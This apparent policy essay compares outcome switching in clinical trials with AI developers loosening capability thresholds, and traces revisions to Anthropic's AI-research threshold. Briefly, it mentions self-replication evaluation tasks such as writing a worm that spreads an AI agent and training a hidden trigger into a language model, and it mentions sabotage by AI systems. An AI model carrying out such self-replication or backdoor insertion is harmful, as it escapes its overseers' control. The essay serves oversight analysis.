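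7. *Does the old line still apply to the current model?* If Heron must still wait four months under the old threshold, its developer gains nothing on this release by loosening the rule for later models. This guards against a threshold tailored to one model, but a company might accept one delay in exchange for freeing every model that follows. It could also rename Heron and present it as the first model under the new rules. And if the old threshold really was a mistake, the wait is wasted. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* goes further and proposes holding today's models to commitments that people might have written in 2020, which leads it to conclude that AI companies should pause development. But nobody wrote those commitments in 2020. Anyone who drafts them now already knows what today's models can do, so a critic's threshold can fail the second question just as a developer's can.

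## Studies of outcome switching in clinical trials

Medical researchers also set a standard in advance and sometimes change it after seeing their results, and outsiders have counted how often this happens. A clinical trial compares patients who receive a treatment with patients who receive something else, often a placebo. Outcomes are what the researchers measure, such as deaths, blood pressure or scores on a depression scale. The trial's plan, called the protocol, names one or a few primary outcomes, which determine whether the trial counts as a success. Outcome switching means reporting different outcomes from those in the plan without saying so. The temptation in AI testing is usually the opposite, because a drug company hopes to find an effect and an AI developer hopes to find that its model is not dangerous.

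### Why trials name a primary outcome first

Suppose a drug does nothing. The patients who take it may still do better on some measure by luck, and researchers conventionally accept a 5% chance of mistaking luck for a real effect. If they test ten independent outcomes, each has a 95% chance of correctly showing nothing. The chance that all ten show nothing is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 60%, so the chance of at least one false success is

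1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

Researchers who measure ten independent outcomes and choose the main one after seeing the results can claim success for a useless drug about 40% of the time, while appearing to run a 5% risk. With 20 independent outcomes, the figure is 64%. Real outcomes overlap. For example, a patient who sleeps better will probably also feel less depressed. Ten outcomes that always moved together would amount to a single test, so the risk in a real trial with ten overlapping outcomes will usually be between 5% and 40%.

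Outcome switching makes it hard for doctors to tell good drugs from bad ones. Imagine that researchers test 100 drugs, of which 20 work, and that a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If they fix one outcome in advance, 16 of the working drugs and 4 of the 80 useless ones will appear to work, so one success in five is false. If they can pick from ten independent outcomes afterwards, about 32 useless drugs will appear to work. Even if all 20 working drugs succeed too, more than 60% of the successes are false.

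Researchers can get the same freedom by keeping an outcome's name and changing its definition. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a reanalysis of one trial under eight definitions of bleeding. The odds ratio, which would be 1 if the treatment made no difference, ranged from 0.23 to 0.94. If the treatment had no effect, a difference at least as large as the one observed would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand trials under some definitions, and in 89% of trials under another. Nobody showed that the original researchers chose their definition to get a particular result, but they could have reported either a large effect or almost none while still naming bleeding as the outcome in their plan.

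The arithmetic also applies to Heron, the hypothetical AI model. Suppose Heron is dangerous and any one test has a 20% chance of missing the danger. A developer that runs five independent tests and then decides which one counts has a 67% chance of getting at least one result that clears Heron.

### What changes between the plan and the paper

Researchers file trial protocols with ethics committees, often without making them public. In *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials*, Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2004) compared the protocols of 102 trials that Danish committees had approved in 1994 and 1995 with the articles that followed. In 82 of these trials, the protocol or the article defined a primary outcome, and 51 of those (62%) had a major discrepancy between the two. Trial researchers had demoted a primary outcome in 26 trials, left one out in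 20, promoted a lesser outcome to primary in 12, and introduced a primary outcome absent from the protocol in 11. Some trials had more than one of these changes.

Chan and colleagues compared each article with the latest version of the protocol, so a change that the researchers had filed with the committee did not count as a discrepancy. None of the articles with discrepancies mentioned an amendment. Of the 49 researchers who answered a questionnaire, 42 said that they had no unreported outcomes, although their protocols and articles showed that they did.

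Public registries, where researchers enter their planned outcomes with a date, made it easier to compare these with the published outcomes. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register trials in advance. Mathieu and colleagues (2009) checked 323 trials published in prominent journals in 2008. Only 147 had an adequate entry, filed before the trial ended and clearly naming a primary outcome, so the rest could not be checked properly. In 46 of the 147 (31%), the published primary outcome differed from the registered one.

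The newest systematic review, *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023), pooled 70 such investigations, covering 6,314 studies, nearly all of them medical. It estimates that between 29% and 37% of studies have a primary outcome discrepancy. Results vary so much between investigations that a new one could plausibly find anything from 10% to 68%, and the review could not explain the variation. It found no sign that newer investigations report fewer discrepancies, though its search ended in 2019. Among studies with a changed outcome, only 4% to 19% disclosed a change.

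More recent checks of single fields found similar problems. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* found major discrepancies in 76 of 285 trials on digestive and liver disease. *Dissemination and outcome reporting bias in clinical malaria intervention trials* found that in 124 of 466 articles, none of the primary outcomes matched the registry, and only four articles gave specific reasons for a mismatch. *Consistency Between Clinical Trial Registry Entries and Journal Publications in Transfusion Medicine* found differences in 8 of 45 trials, a somewhat lower rate.

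Those 45 trials were compared with their final registry entries, so the comparison would miss cases where researchers changed the entry during the trial and then published the new outcome. To catch such changes, *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials* traced the full history of registry entries for 1,746 trials at German university hospitals. Someone checking an AI developer's conduct against its safety framework has the same problem if only the current version is online.

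### Why a discrepancy seldom reveals a motive

Researchers sometimes change an outcome for good reasons, such as when a measurement proves impractical or new evidence discredits it, and the rules for trials allow amendments in such cases. Some discrepancies also come from protocols that never named a primary outcome. Protocols and articles usually do not show whether the researchers already knew the results when they made the change.

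The direction of the changes offers some evidence of why researchers switch outcomes. If they do it to get a positive result, most changes should favour statistically significant findings. Of the 51 trials with discrepancies in the Danish files, 16 had changes that favoured significant results, 14 had changes that favoured nonsignificant ones, and the rest were mixed or unclear. Mathieu and colleagues could judge the direction in only 23 trials, but in 19 of those the change favoured a significant result.

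The direction of the changes allows a rough estimate of how many were biased. Suppose that a biased change always favours a significant result and an honest one does so half the time. If 19 of 23 changes favour significance, then about 65% of the changes are biased. In the 2023 review, the share favouring significance is between 49% and 66%, so between none and about a third of the changes would be biased. Even on the highest of these estimates, about 35% of the changes are honest, and their direction alone doesn't show which trials they were in.

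The assumptions behind this calculation are shaky. As Chan and colleagues note, researchers might drop a significant result because it favoured the rival treatment, which would count as a change towards nonsignificance. They might also want a nonsignificant result, especially when the outcome is a side effect. The side-effect case is the closest to AI testing. In the Danish trials, researchers were more likely to report a harm in full if it was statistically significant, the opposite of what a simple cover-up would produce. But on average, they reported 65% of a trial's harm outcomes too incompletely for others to combine them with results from other trials.

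Industry funding is not a reliable guide to motive either. In the 2023 review, industry-funded studies were somewhat less likely to have an outcome discrepancy. Companies could be following their plans more carefully, or they could be writing plans that they have less need to change.

### Study 329

Lawsuits and a reanalysis of the original data revealed far more about one notorious trial, Study 329, than a comparison of documents could. The drug company SmithKline Beecham, now GlaxoSmithKline, sponsored the trial, which tested the antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) in 275 adolescents with depression. A 2001 article about the trial concluded that the drug was safe and effective for patients aged 12 to 18.

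*Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reanalysed the trial's data using the outcomes its researchers had planned to use. The news site MDedge reports that scores on a standard depression scale fell by an average of 10.7 points with paroxetine and 9.1 with placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain. Paroxetine did no better than placebo on any planned primary or secondary outcome. The claim that it worked therefore relied on measures that were not in the plan.

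The reanalysis also reached a different conclusion about safety. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* explains that Le Noury and colleagues had access to the original case report forms for 34% of participants. These forms let them do what the published tables alone would not have allowed, which was to reclassify some harms they judged the first researchers had miscategorized, such as "mood lability" for what they considered suicidality.

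According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, court documents showed that a medical communications company wrote every draft of the 2001 article, with limited input from the academics named as its authors. SmithKline Beecham then sent the article to doctors who were prescribing paroxetine (Paxil) to young people, a use that US regulators had never approved. New York's attorney general sued the company for consumer fraud in 2004. In 2012, GlaxoSmithKline agreed to pay $3 billion to settle civil and criminal charges. The charges included unlawful promotion of Paxil for adolescents and allegations that the company had helped to prepare and publish a misleading article.

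The journal attached no warning to the article until 2025, when it published an "expression of concern" shortly after a lawyer sued to force a retraction. A judge dismissed that lawsuit in March 2026 because the lawyer had not shown that the article counted as a consumer good under local law. Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026) reports that the journal's review was still open at the time, almost 25 years after publication.

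People investigated Study 329 closely because it looked bad, so it cannot show how often outcome switching is deliberate. To establish what had happened, outsiders needed the original plan, the patient data and internal documents that the company had not meant to publish.

### What happened when outsiders pointed out switches

In *COMPare* (2019), Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues at Oxford checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015, and tried to correct switched outcomes as they appeared. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a reporting standard that requires researchers to disclose and explain any change to a trial's outcomes.

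The 67 trial plans contained 97 primary outcomes, 19 of which were missing from the published reports. Of the 818 secondary outcomes, 367 were missing. The trial researchers had also added 365 outcomes without saying that they were new. The team checking the reports found problems in 58 trials and sent the journals a correction letter about each trial.

The journals published 23 of the 58 letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none, while *The Lancet* published 16 of 20, after an average delay of 150 days. The *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* put all of theirs online. Only one of the 58 letters led to a formal correction of a trial's outcomes. The *New England Journal* said that it had never required authors to comply with CONSORT, and that interested readers could compare the documents for themselves. Goldacre and colleagues had found that this comparison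 took one to seven hours per trial, and most of the trials had no publicly available protocol from before they started.

The editors of *Annals* objected to the exercise itself, writing that planned outcomes can turn out to be poor or wrong, and that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship". This is a fair point about trials, and AI developers make a similar one about early thresholds. But it was not a good answer to these letters, because Goldacre and colleagues counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the article disclosed the change. They had added two outcomes to their own study after writing its plan, and disclosed that they had done so.

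They also chose not to judge whether the reasons for a change were good. If the same standard applied to AI thresholds, a developer could loosen one to release Heron and pass the check by announcing the change in a changelog. Disclosure is more useful in a medical journal, where readers who know about a switch can discount the result. Knowing that a developer has loosened a threshold doesn't replace the four months of outside safeguard testing that the old threshold would have required.

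The 2023 review mentions a trial in which sending peer reviewers information about a study's registration did not reduce discrepancies.

### Heart trials before and after registration

If fixing outcomes in public stops researchers from choosing convenient ones, fewer trials should succeed once registration is required. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. The investigators had registered all of the later trials before publishing their results, and none of the earlier ones.

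Registration and publication date coincide perfectly in this sample, so nobody can separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin found that the later trials were no less likely to use a placebo for comparison, so tougher comparisons do not explain the drop. Industry support was common in the later trials, but if anything it would have pushed towards positive results. However, ordinary heart care had also improved, which leaves a new treatment less room to help, and the institute had become more directly involved in running trials. Kaplan and Irvin say that their study cannot show that registration caused the decline.

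The dates in their tables are another reason for caution, because 18 of the 25 later trials began before 2000, the year the US registry opened. The investigators in those 18 trials could have registered outcomes before seeing the results, but not before the trial started. Some may have fixed their outcomes years earlier in a private protocol, in which case the protocol, rather than the public registry, kept them from switching.

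A comparison within the later trials is more informative because it does not depend on what else changed over time. In 12 of the 25, some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome showed a significant benefit. If the investigators could have chosen their primary outcome afterwards, almost half of these trials might have reported a success, close to the 57% before 2000. This shows how much outcome switching could have raised the success rate, but it does not show that investigators in the earlier trials switched outcomes.

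## Rules for amending a trial protocol and how far they fit AI thresholds

Researchers may change a clinical trial's primary outcome after the trial has begun. Goldacre and colleagues objected only to changes that researchers did not disclose. Medicine has detailed rules for making such changes openly. These rules are a useful precedent for AI developers who want to revise a capability threshold without looking evasive.

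### How researchers change a plan openly

Before enrolling anyone, researchers must submit the full protocol to an ethics committee for approval. The *SPIRIT 2025 statement*, the current guideline on what a protocol should contain, calls the protocol a living document that researchers often amend. Every version should include the dates and descriptions of all changes. Researchers should report important amendments to the ethics committee and the public registry as they happen, and again when they publish the results.

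Researchers also have to decide how to analyse the data before they know what the data show. In a blinded trial, patients and doctors don't know who is getting the drug until unblinding. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common guidelines, wants the full analysis plan documented "before knowledge of the study results", as ACRO and TransCelerate's *Safeguard Blinding in Data Governance* (2025) quotes it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has adopted an older ICH guideline as its *E9 Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials*. That guideline covers a blind review of the data, the final version of the analysis plan and a record of any departures from the plan, according to *ICH Statistical Principles for clinical trials E9*, a summary by the European research network ECRIN.

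The *CONSORT 2025 statement* updates the reporting standard endorsed by the journals that Goldacre and colleagues checked. Its 30-item checklist includes an item on where readers can find the protocol and analysis plan. The *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* uses an eczema trial as an example of a properly explained change. New evidence suggested that a smaller improvement in symptoms was worth detecting than the researchers had assumed, so they raised their target from 200 patients to 303. The change made their own work harder, which is some evidence that they made it for good reasons.

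These rules leave a lot to judgement. *Frequency and nature of changes in primary outcome measures* (Zarin, Tse and Williams, 2009) points out that registries let outsiders track changes but that no standard separates important changes from unimportant ones.

A regulator can refuse to accept a convenient new outcome. In the Physicians' Health Study, a large trial of aspirin, the monitoring committee recommended stopping because aspirin seemed unlikely to reduce deaths, the primary outcome. By then there was evidence that it prevented heart attacks, but the FDA did not approve it for that use because the researchers had not named heart attacks as their primary outcome.

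Researchers can also plan for a change. For example, they might start with two doses and continue with the one that has better results halfway through. FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft ICH guideline, requires them to write the possible changes into the protocol before the trial starts, along with the rule they expect to follow. They must also correct their statistics for having looked early. Without that correction, using the halfway results to decide how many patients to add can more than double the risk of a false success. The draft does not cover unplanned changes, or changes based entirely on information from outside the trial.

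### Evans's independence test

The statistician Evans (2007), in *When and How Can Endpoints Be Changed after Initiation*, gives a test for unplanned changes to a trial's endpoints, or outcomes. Changing an endpoint may have merit if the decision is independent of the trial's own data. Evans asks where the new information came from, whether anyone has reviewed the trial's data on the outcome or anything related to it, and who is making the decision. Evans considers the last question the most important, because the people deciding should know nothing about the results.

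People can learn how a drug is doing even if they never see separate results for the drug and placebo groups. Suppose that 60% of all patients in a trial are recovering, and doctors know that about 40% usually recover on a placebo. If the two groups are the same size, about 80% must be recovering on the drug, so anyone who sees the combined figure can guess the result. A doctor may also get a sense of how the drug is doing from treating patients. Evans therefore doubts that sponsors, investigators or a monitoring committee that has seen interim data should decide whether to amend the protocol, and suggests leaving the decision to an outside committee that hasn't seen any of the data.

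The heart-drug trial CAPRICORN is a borderline case. Its monitoring committee noticed that fewer patients were dying overall than expected, so the trial was too small to detect an effect on deaths. *The use of interim data and Data Monitoring Committee recommendations* describes how the trial's steering committee kept deaths as one primary outcome and added a second, death or admission to hospital for heart problems. The committee split the usual 5% allowance for a false positive, giving 4.5% to the new outcome and 0.5% to the old one. This gave the trial a second way to succeed but made the standard for the original outcome much stricter.

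Evans allows one exception to independence. In a very large, long trial, researchers can use data from an early stage to choose their outcomes, as long as they test those outcomes only on data collected afterwards.

### The remdesivir trial

In 2020, the team running the Adaptive Covid-19 Treatment Trial (ACTT-1) changed the trial's primary outcome while patients were still enrolling. The trial compared the antiviral remdesivir with a placebo in adults hospitalized with Covid-19. The dates come from the team's preliminary report (Beigel, 2020) and the trial's registry history. *Efficacy and harms of remdesivir for the treatment of COVID-19* describes part of that history.

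| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 February | Registered primary outcome: the patient's condition on day 15, on a 7-point scale |
| 21 February | Enrolment begins |
| 20 March | Registry entry changes to an 8-point scale |
| 22 March | Trial statisticians propose time to recovery as the primary outcome; 72 patients have enrolled |
| 2 April | The team finalises the amendment |
| 19 April | Enrolment ends, with 1,063 patients in the trial |
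| About 20 April | Registry entry changes to time to recovery |
| 27 April | The monitoring board reviews the results |

The team made the change because Covid-19 seemed to last longer than doctors had first thought. If a drug helped people recover on day 20 instead of day 25, a single check on day 15 could miss the benefit. Time to recovery, measured over 28 days, would capture it.

The change does well on Evans's test. The new information came from outside the trial. Beigel and colleagues report that the statisticians did not know who was getting the drug, had no outcome data, and proposed the change before any interim data existed. Patients who had enrolled in the previous two weeks had not reached day 15. But the statisticians worked on the trial, and Evans would prefer an outside committee. The registry entry also did not change until more than two weeks after the amendment was final.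 Outsiders can check these dates, but they have to trust the team's account of what the statisticians knew.

The old outcome stayed in the report as the key secondary outcome, so readers could see whether the switch had mattered. On the new outcome, patients given remdesivir recovered in a median of 11 days, compared with 15 on placebo. On the old one, their odds of being in better condition on day 15 were 1.5 times as high (plausible range 1.18 to 1.91). Both differences were statistically significant, so the switch did not turn a failure into a success, although the two results are not independent because both came from the same daily scale. The report also included the weaker result for deaths. By day 14, an estimated 7.1% of patients had died on remdesivir and 11.9% on placebo, a difference that could have been chance. *Remdesivir for the Treatment of Covid-19*, the final report, gives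 a similar recovery result, 10 days against 15.

Changing a trial's outcome measure for a good outside reason can still cause statistical problems. *Group‐Sequential Designs With an Externally‐Driven Change of Primary Endpoint* (Yarahmadi, Dodd and colleagues, 2025) considers a trial whose researchers have already checked the old outcome and could have stopped early if it looked good. If they stop when the old outcome looks good by luck, a related new outcome will probably look good too, so the usual test produces too many false successes. Something similar could happen with AI if a developer picks the version of a model that scored lowest on the old danger test and then adopts a new test for sound reasons. Part of that low score may have been luck, which will carry over if the two tests share sources of error.

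ISCHEMIA, an $84 million heart trial, shows why it matters when the rules for amending a protocol become public. Its researchers changed the primary outcome in January 2018, about 11 months before the seven-year trial was due to finish. The original outcome counted heart attacks and cardiovascular deaths, and they added resuscitated cardiac arrests and hospital admissions for unstable angina or heart failure. The BMJ's *Stent trial researchers are accused of changing endpoints to suit results* reports that critics accused them of moving the goalposts. The trial's 2012 protocol did let an independent panel change the outcome if the combined number of events was too low. But according to *Downstream Change of the Primary Endpoint in the ISCHEMIA Trial*, that protocol appeared on the public registry only in February 2018, so critics could not have known about the rule at the time of the change,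 when it would have reassured them most.

### Which rules fit AI thresholds

Some evidence about AI thresholds comes from trials with human volunteers. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) notes that studies of how much AI helps people make weapons have moved from qualitative demonstrations to randomised controlled trials. The rules for amending a trial can apply directly to these studies. For example, Hong and colleagues did not yet know which participants had used AI when they relaxed their definition of success.

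*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that high-risk organisations register their research plans with an outside authority, and cites ethics boards and FDA review of trials as existing examples. The proposal is about research plans, not thresholds. The rule-by-rule comparison in the table extrapolates from medicine and is not an established view among trial experts or AI developers.

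| Rule for trials | Equivalent for an AI threshold | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Register the outcome in advance | Publish the threshold, tests and decision rule before testing the model | Good, though some test questions must stay secret |
| Date each amendment and keep the old versions | Keep every version of the framework online | Good |
| Report the change, the reason and both outcomes | Report the result under the old and new thresholds | Good |
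| Fix the analysis before unblinding | Fix the decision rule before seeing the scores | Partial, because scores arrive throughout training |
| Keep people who know the results out of the decision | Keep people who know the model's abilities out of the decision | Poor |
| Divide a fixed allowance for error | Limit the total risk from repeated revisions | Poor, because nobody knows how many models the threshold will cover |
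| Obtain outside approval | Obtain approval from someone independent of the company | Possible, but usually nobody outside has the power to refuse |

Registration works only if the registered outcome is precise. In Evans's example, a protocol names "CD4 count", a measure of immune cells, as its outcome. This could mean the count at week 24, the change since the start, a doubling, or a rise of at least 50 cells, and researchers could try all four and report the best. A threshold such as "meaningful assistance" leaves a developer the same freedom unless the developer also registers the tests and decision rule. If test questions about weapons have to stay secret, the developer could deposit them with an outside body that would later confirm they had not changed.

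Keeping old versions is simple, but developers do not always do it. *Silent Revision* identifies nine files that developers replaced with altered text at the same web address or under the same version label. Two of the nine had material changes.

Reporting results under both the old and new definitions may be the most useful rule to adopt from trial protocols. Suppose the developer of Heron, the hypothetical model, rewrites its threshold to require help "at every stage" of making a weapon. It would have to report that it could not show Heron was below the old threshold, and that Heron is below the new one. Readers would then know that the release depends on the revision. If Heron were below both thresholds, the revision would make no difference to this release, and a dispute about motives could wait. Reporting both results adds little work, at most another round of the old tests. If an old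 result is misleading, for example because the questions had leaked into the training data, the developer can report it and explain the problem.

### The trouble with blinding

Drug companies can run a trial without seeing how each group is doing, but AI developers need to see results as they test, because safety depends on finding dangerous abilities early. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) recommends testing for these abilities during training and immediately afterwards. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template from an organisation that evaluates AI models, adds forecasts of how much computing power would take a model past its thresholds. A developer that follows this advice may know well in advance that a model will cross a threshold.

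The draft guideline on adaptive trials addresses a similar problem by limiting access to unblinded interim results, generally to people from outside the sponsor who have no conflict of interest. An AI developer could let one team see the scores and another write the thresholds, but the same executives would probably approve both the revision and the release. The people writing the thresholds would also have a fair idea of what the next model can do, because they would know the company's earlier models and its rivals' products. They could not write sensible thresholds without knowing something about current models.

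Evans's two-stage exception fits AI better than blinding does. The AI equivalent is to keep Heron under the old threshold and apply the revised one only to later models. The comparison is imperfect because the second stage of a trial uses new patients, while the next model will probably be a stronger version of Heron whose scores the developer can partly predict.

### Where the precedent is weak, and where AI needs stricter rules

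Unlike a trial, which ends, a threshold applies to one model after another until someone replaces it. Evans thinks changes to a trial's outcomes should be uncommon. Holding AI developers to the same standard would be unfair, since a threshold from 2023 may rest on outdated assumptions about models. But repeated loosening adds risk. If each loosening had an independent 10% chance of freeing a dangerous model from restrictions, five would have a 41% chance of freeing at least one. Medical researchers control accumulated error by dividing a fixed allowance for it, as the CAPRICORN team did. A developer that doesn't know how many times it will revise its threshold has no obvious way to divide such an allowance.

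The small number of AI developers also weakens the precedent. The 2023 review of outcome switching could draw on thousands of studies, while *Silent Revision* covers twelve developers, only seven of which had published at least two labelled versions of their frameworks. With so few cases, nobody can estimate with much confidence what share of threshold revisions are evasive, so an observer has to rely more on the record of each revision.

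Other differences call for stricter rules than medicine has. The FDA could refuse to approve aspirin for preventing heart attacks, but usually no regulator has to approve a change to an AI threshold. All twelve frameworks covered by *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* include a policy on updates, but a company can change an update policy it wrote itself. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) warns that companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a threshold. It concludes that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds and governments to enforce them.

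Drug companies also have a commercial reason to measure well that AI developers lack. A sloppy trial with too few patients will often miss a real benefit, and the company then loses the chance to sell the drug. Under a rule-in standard, however, an AI developer can release its model when a sloppy test misses a real danger, as it often will. People who join a drug trial have also agreed to take the risk, while most of the people a dangerous AI model could hurt have not.

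The ACTT-1 team went from a proposal to a final amendment in 11 days during a pandemic, which weakens the objection developers might raise that outside approval would take too long. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* does describe ethics boards and FDA review as much slower than an automated process could be. But Heron's developer would save four months by loosening its threshold, so it could reasonably wait a few weeks for an outside decision.

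## Anthropic's AI research threshold, compared version by version

Between September 2023 and July 2026, Anthropic rewrote one of its capability thresholds five times. The threshold at first covered AI models that could copy themselves, and later covered models that speed up the development of better AI. Anthropic worries about this second ability partly because it could make every other threat in the policy arrive very quickly. In November 2026, the company announced it had met the threshold.

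| Version | What crosses the line | Direction | Where the best models stood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 19 September 2023 | Passing half of a set of self-replication tasks | First version | Claude 2 was below the line |
| 2.0, 15 October 2024 | Doing an entry-level researcher's job, or doubling the 2018–2024 pace of progress | Looser on replication, tighter on research | All models were below the line |
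| 2.1, 31 March 2025 | The same two abilities, now separate levels 4 and 5 | Little change | All models were below both levels |
| 3.0, 24 February 2026 | Fitting two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Looser, because level 4 disappeared | Claude Opus 4.6 was below level 4, though Anthropic found this hard to establish |
| 3.1, 2 April 2026 | Replacing all of Anthropic's researchers, or doubling the pace expected without AI | Mixed | Opus 4.6 had been below level 4 in February |
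| 3.4, 8 July 2026 | As in 3.1, but the pace must also be double the fastest earlier one | Looser | Models of mid-July were very close to the line, or past it |

Anthropic's changelog lists no change to this threshold in versions 2.2, 3.2 and 3.3.

### From self-replication to AI research

In its first policy, Anthropic (2023) was concerned about a model that could gather money, run copies of itself and avoid shutdown. It planned to test for early signs of these abilities with tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours. The five sample tasks included writing a worm that spreads an AI agent to poorly protected computers and training a hidden trigger into a different language model. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries. If it passed half of the tasks, Anthropic would have to pause training unless it already had security strong enough to keep out most criminals.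 AI research came up only in a rough guess about the next safety level, which might cover a model that would give a malicious AI project a massive boost.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) turned self-replication from a trigger into a "checkpoint". The policy still defined it by tasks of two to eight hours, but reaching it would now trigger only further testing, and Anthropic would "aim to have met (or be close to meeting)" the stronger security standard by then. The company explained that it had picked the original trigger to have some line while it learned more about the threats, and that it now believed models at this level did not need the stronger safeguards.

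This change loosened the policy, and Anthropic cited no new evidence for it. The explanation does fit what the company wrote in 2023, that a model at this level would probably not survive in the real world or get past even simple security measures. In a review of its first year, Anthropic also admitted that it had replaced the sample tasks in its latest tests before changing the policy. The old text can be read as requiring an amendment first, but the lapse was small because the 2023 policy had called the tasks placeholders.

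The same version tightened the policy by adding the first real threshold for AI research. A model could cross it by fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher, or by causing "dramatic acceleration", which Anthropic defined in terms of effective compute, a measure of training compute that adjusts for better methods. The company estimated that from 2018 to 2024 the effective compute behind the world's best model grew about 35-fold a year: 4.2-fold from more computing power, 2.8-fold from better algorithms and 3-fold from improvements after training. Two years at that pace would multiply effective compute by 35 × 35 = 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000. A model crossed the threshold if Anthropic "observed or projected" that it would cause growth of that size within a single year.

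### Two levels become one

*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) split the two routes into separate levels. Level 4 was the automated entry-level researcher, and level 5 was dramatic acceleration. Anthropic said it wanted to clarify which abilities would require safeguards beyond its existing standard, as it had promised in 2024 to do.

The abilities stayed the same, as the full wording in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) shows, but some requirements became stricter and others looser. In 2024 Anthropic had expected to need security against theft by states once a model crossed the threshold by either route, especially for acceleration. After the revision, level 5 firmly required that security and level 4 did not. Level 4 did require an "affirmative case", a written argument that identifies the risks from models pursuing goals their makers never intended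 and explains how the company has reduced them.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross level 4. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced levels 4 and 5 with one threshold, the ability to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This is close to the old level 5.

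Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to treat a model as over the threshold if it could not show that the model was far enough below it. Its growing doubts about level 4 were therefore making the duties more likely to apply. Once Anthropic removed level 4, those doubts no longer had any effect. The new threshold would trigger only when Anthropic determined that a model had the ability, which is a switch from rule-out to rule-in in the terms used for Heron, the hypothetical model. Anthropic even wrote in version 3.0 that it might be sensible to add earlier thresholds with lighter duties, although level 4 had been such a threshold.

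The case for Anthropic is that it kept most of the level 4 duty. When it launched Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 on the day it announced that the model was below level 4. Version 3.0 also gave sabotage by heavily used AI systems its own threshold and required regular Risk Reports on all public models. So the current model got something like an affirmative case, without anyone having to settle whether it could replace a junior researcher.

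Critics objected more to the rewrite as a whole, which also dropped the company's commitment to pause. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on for important decisions, and that its basic design principle is flexibility. The changes to the AI research threshold fit that description of flexibility, because Anthropic removed the level it was closest to reaching and left itself to decide when a model had reached the next one.

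### Why doubling a ninefold gain makes 81

After readers pointed out that the phrase about compressing two years into one was ambiguous, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) clarified that it refers to the pace of AI progress, not researchers' productivity, and gave an example. If computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Gains multiply from year to year, so two normal years give a 9 × 9 = 81-fold gain, and doubling the pace means achieving that in one year. An 18-fold gain in one year is twice the normal gain, but only about 1.3 times the normal pace.

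By the same numbers, doubling researchers' output is a much easier target. Even on the generous assumption that doubling their output also doubles the pace at which algorithms improve, algorithms would improve 9-fold in a year instead of 3-fold. If computing power still only triples, the total gain is 27-fold, or one and a half times the normal pace. To reach 81-fold with the same growth in computing power, the researchers would have to improve algorithms 27-fold in a year, three times their usual pace.

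The earlier versions support the harder reading, though choosing it looks suspicious on its own. In 2024 and 2025, Anthropic defined acceleration by growth in effective compute, which measures progress rather than staff output. The April edit restored the older meaning on this point.

The April edit also introduced a new baseline. It replaced the fixed average for 2018 to 2024 with the pace Anthropic would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions". Outsiders could look up the historical average, but they can't observe how fast progress would have been without AI. Anthropic also required it to be plausible that automated research accounted for a substantial part of the doubling. A doubling that came simply from buying more chips might have counted under the 2024 definition, but no longer does. The company also added a second way to cross the threshold, by building models that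 could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. This addition can only make a crossing more likely, though replacing everyone is much harder than replacing one junior researcher.

Anthropic played down the significance of rewording the threshold, but conceded in the policy's changelog that the edit had involved "some substantive changes", which is the more accurate description.

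### When AI only makes up for a slowdown

The April wording raised a new problem, because whether the pace of progress has doubled can depend on the baseline. Suppose AI used to improve 9-fold a year, but without help from AI tools it would now improve only 3-fold a year. That is half the old pace, since two years of 3-fold gains make 9. If AI tools bring progress back up to 9-fold a year, the pace is double what it would be without them but the same as it was in the past.

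In July, Anthropic decided that this case does not cross the threshold. Since version 3.4, crossing it has required progress at double both the pace expected without AI and the fastest pace the company has seen without significant AI help, sustained over at least three generations of models. In the example, the fastest earlier pace was 9-fold a year, so Anthropic would need to see or expect an 81-fold gain. The table shows both comparisons for some invented cases.

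| Gain expected without AI | Fastest earlier gain | Actual gain with AI | Double the pace without AI? | Double the fastest earlier pace? | Pace test in version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 9-fold | 81-fold | Yes | Yes | Met |
| 3-fold | 9-fold | 9-fold | Yes | No | Not met |
| 3-fold | 9-fold | 27-fold | Yes | No | Not met |
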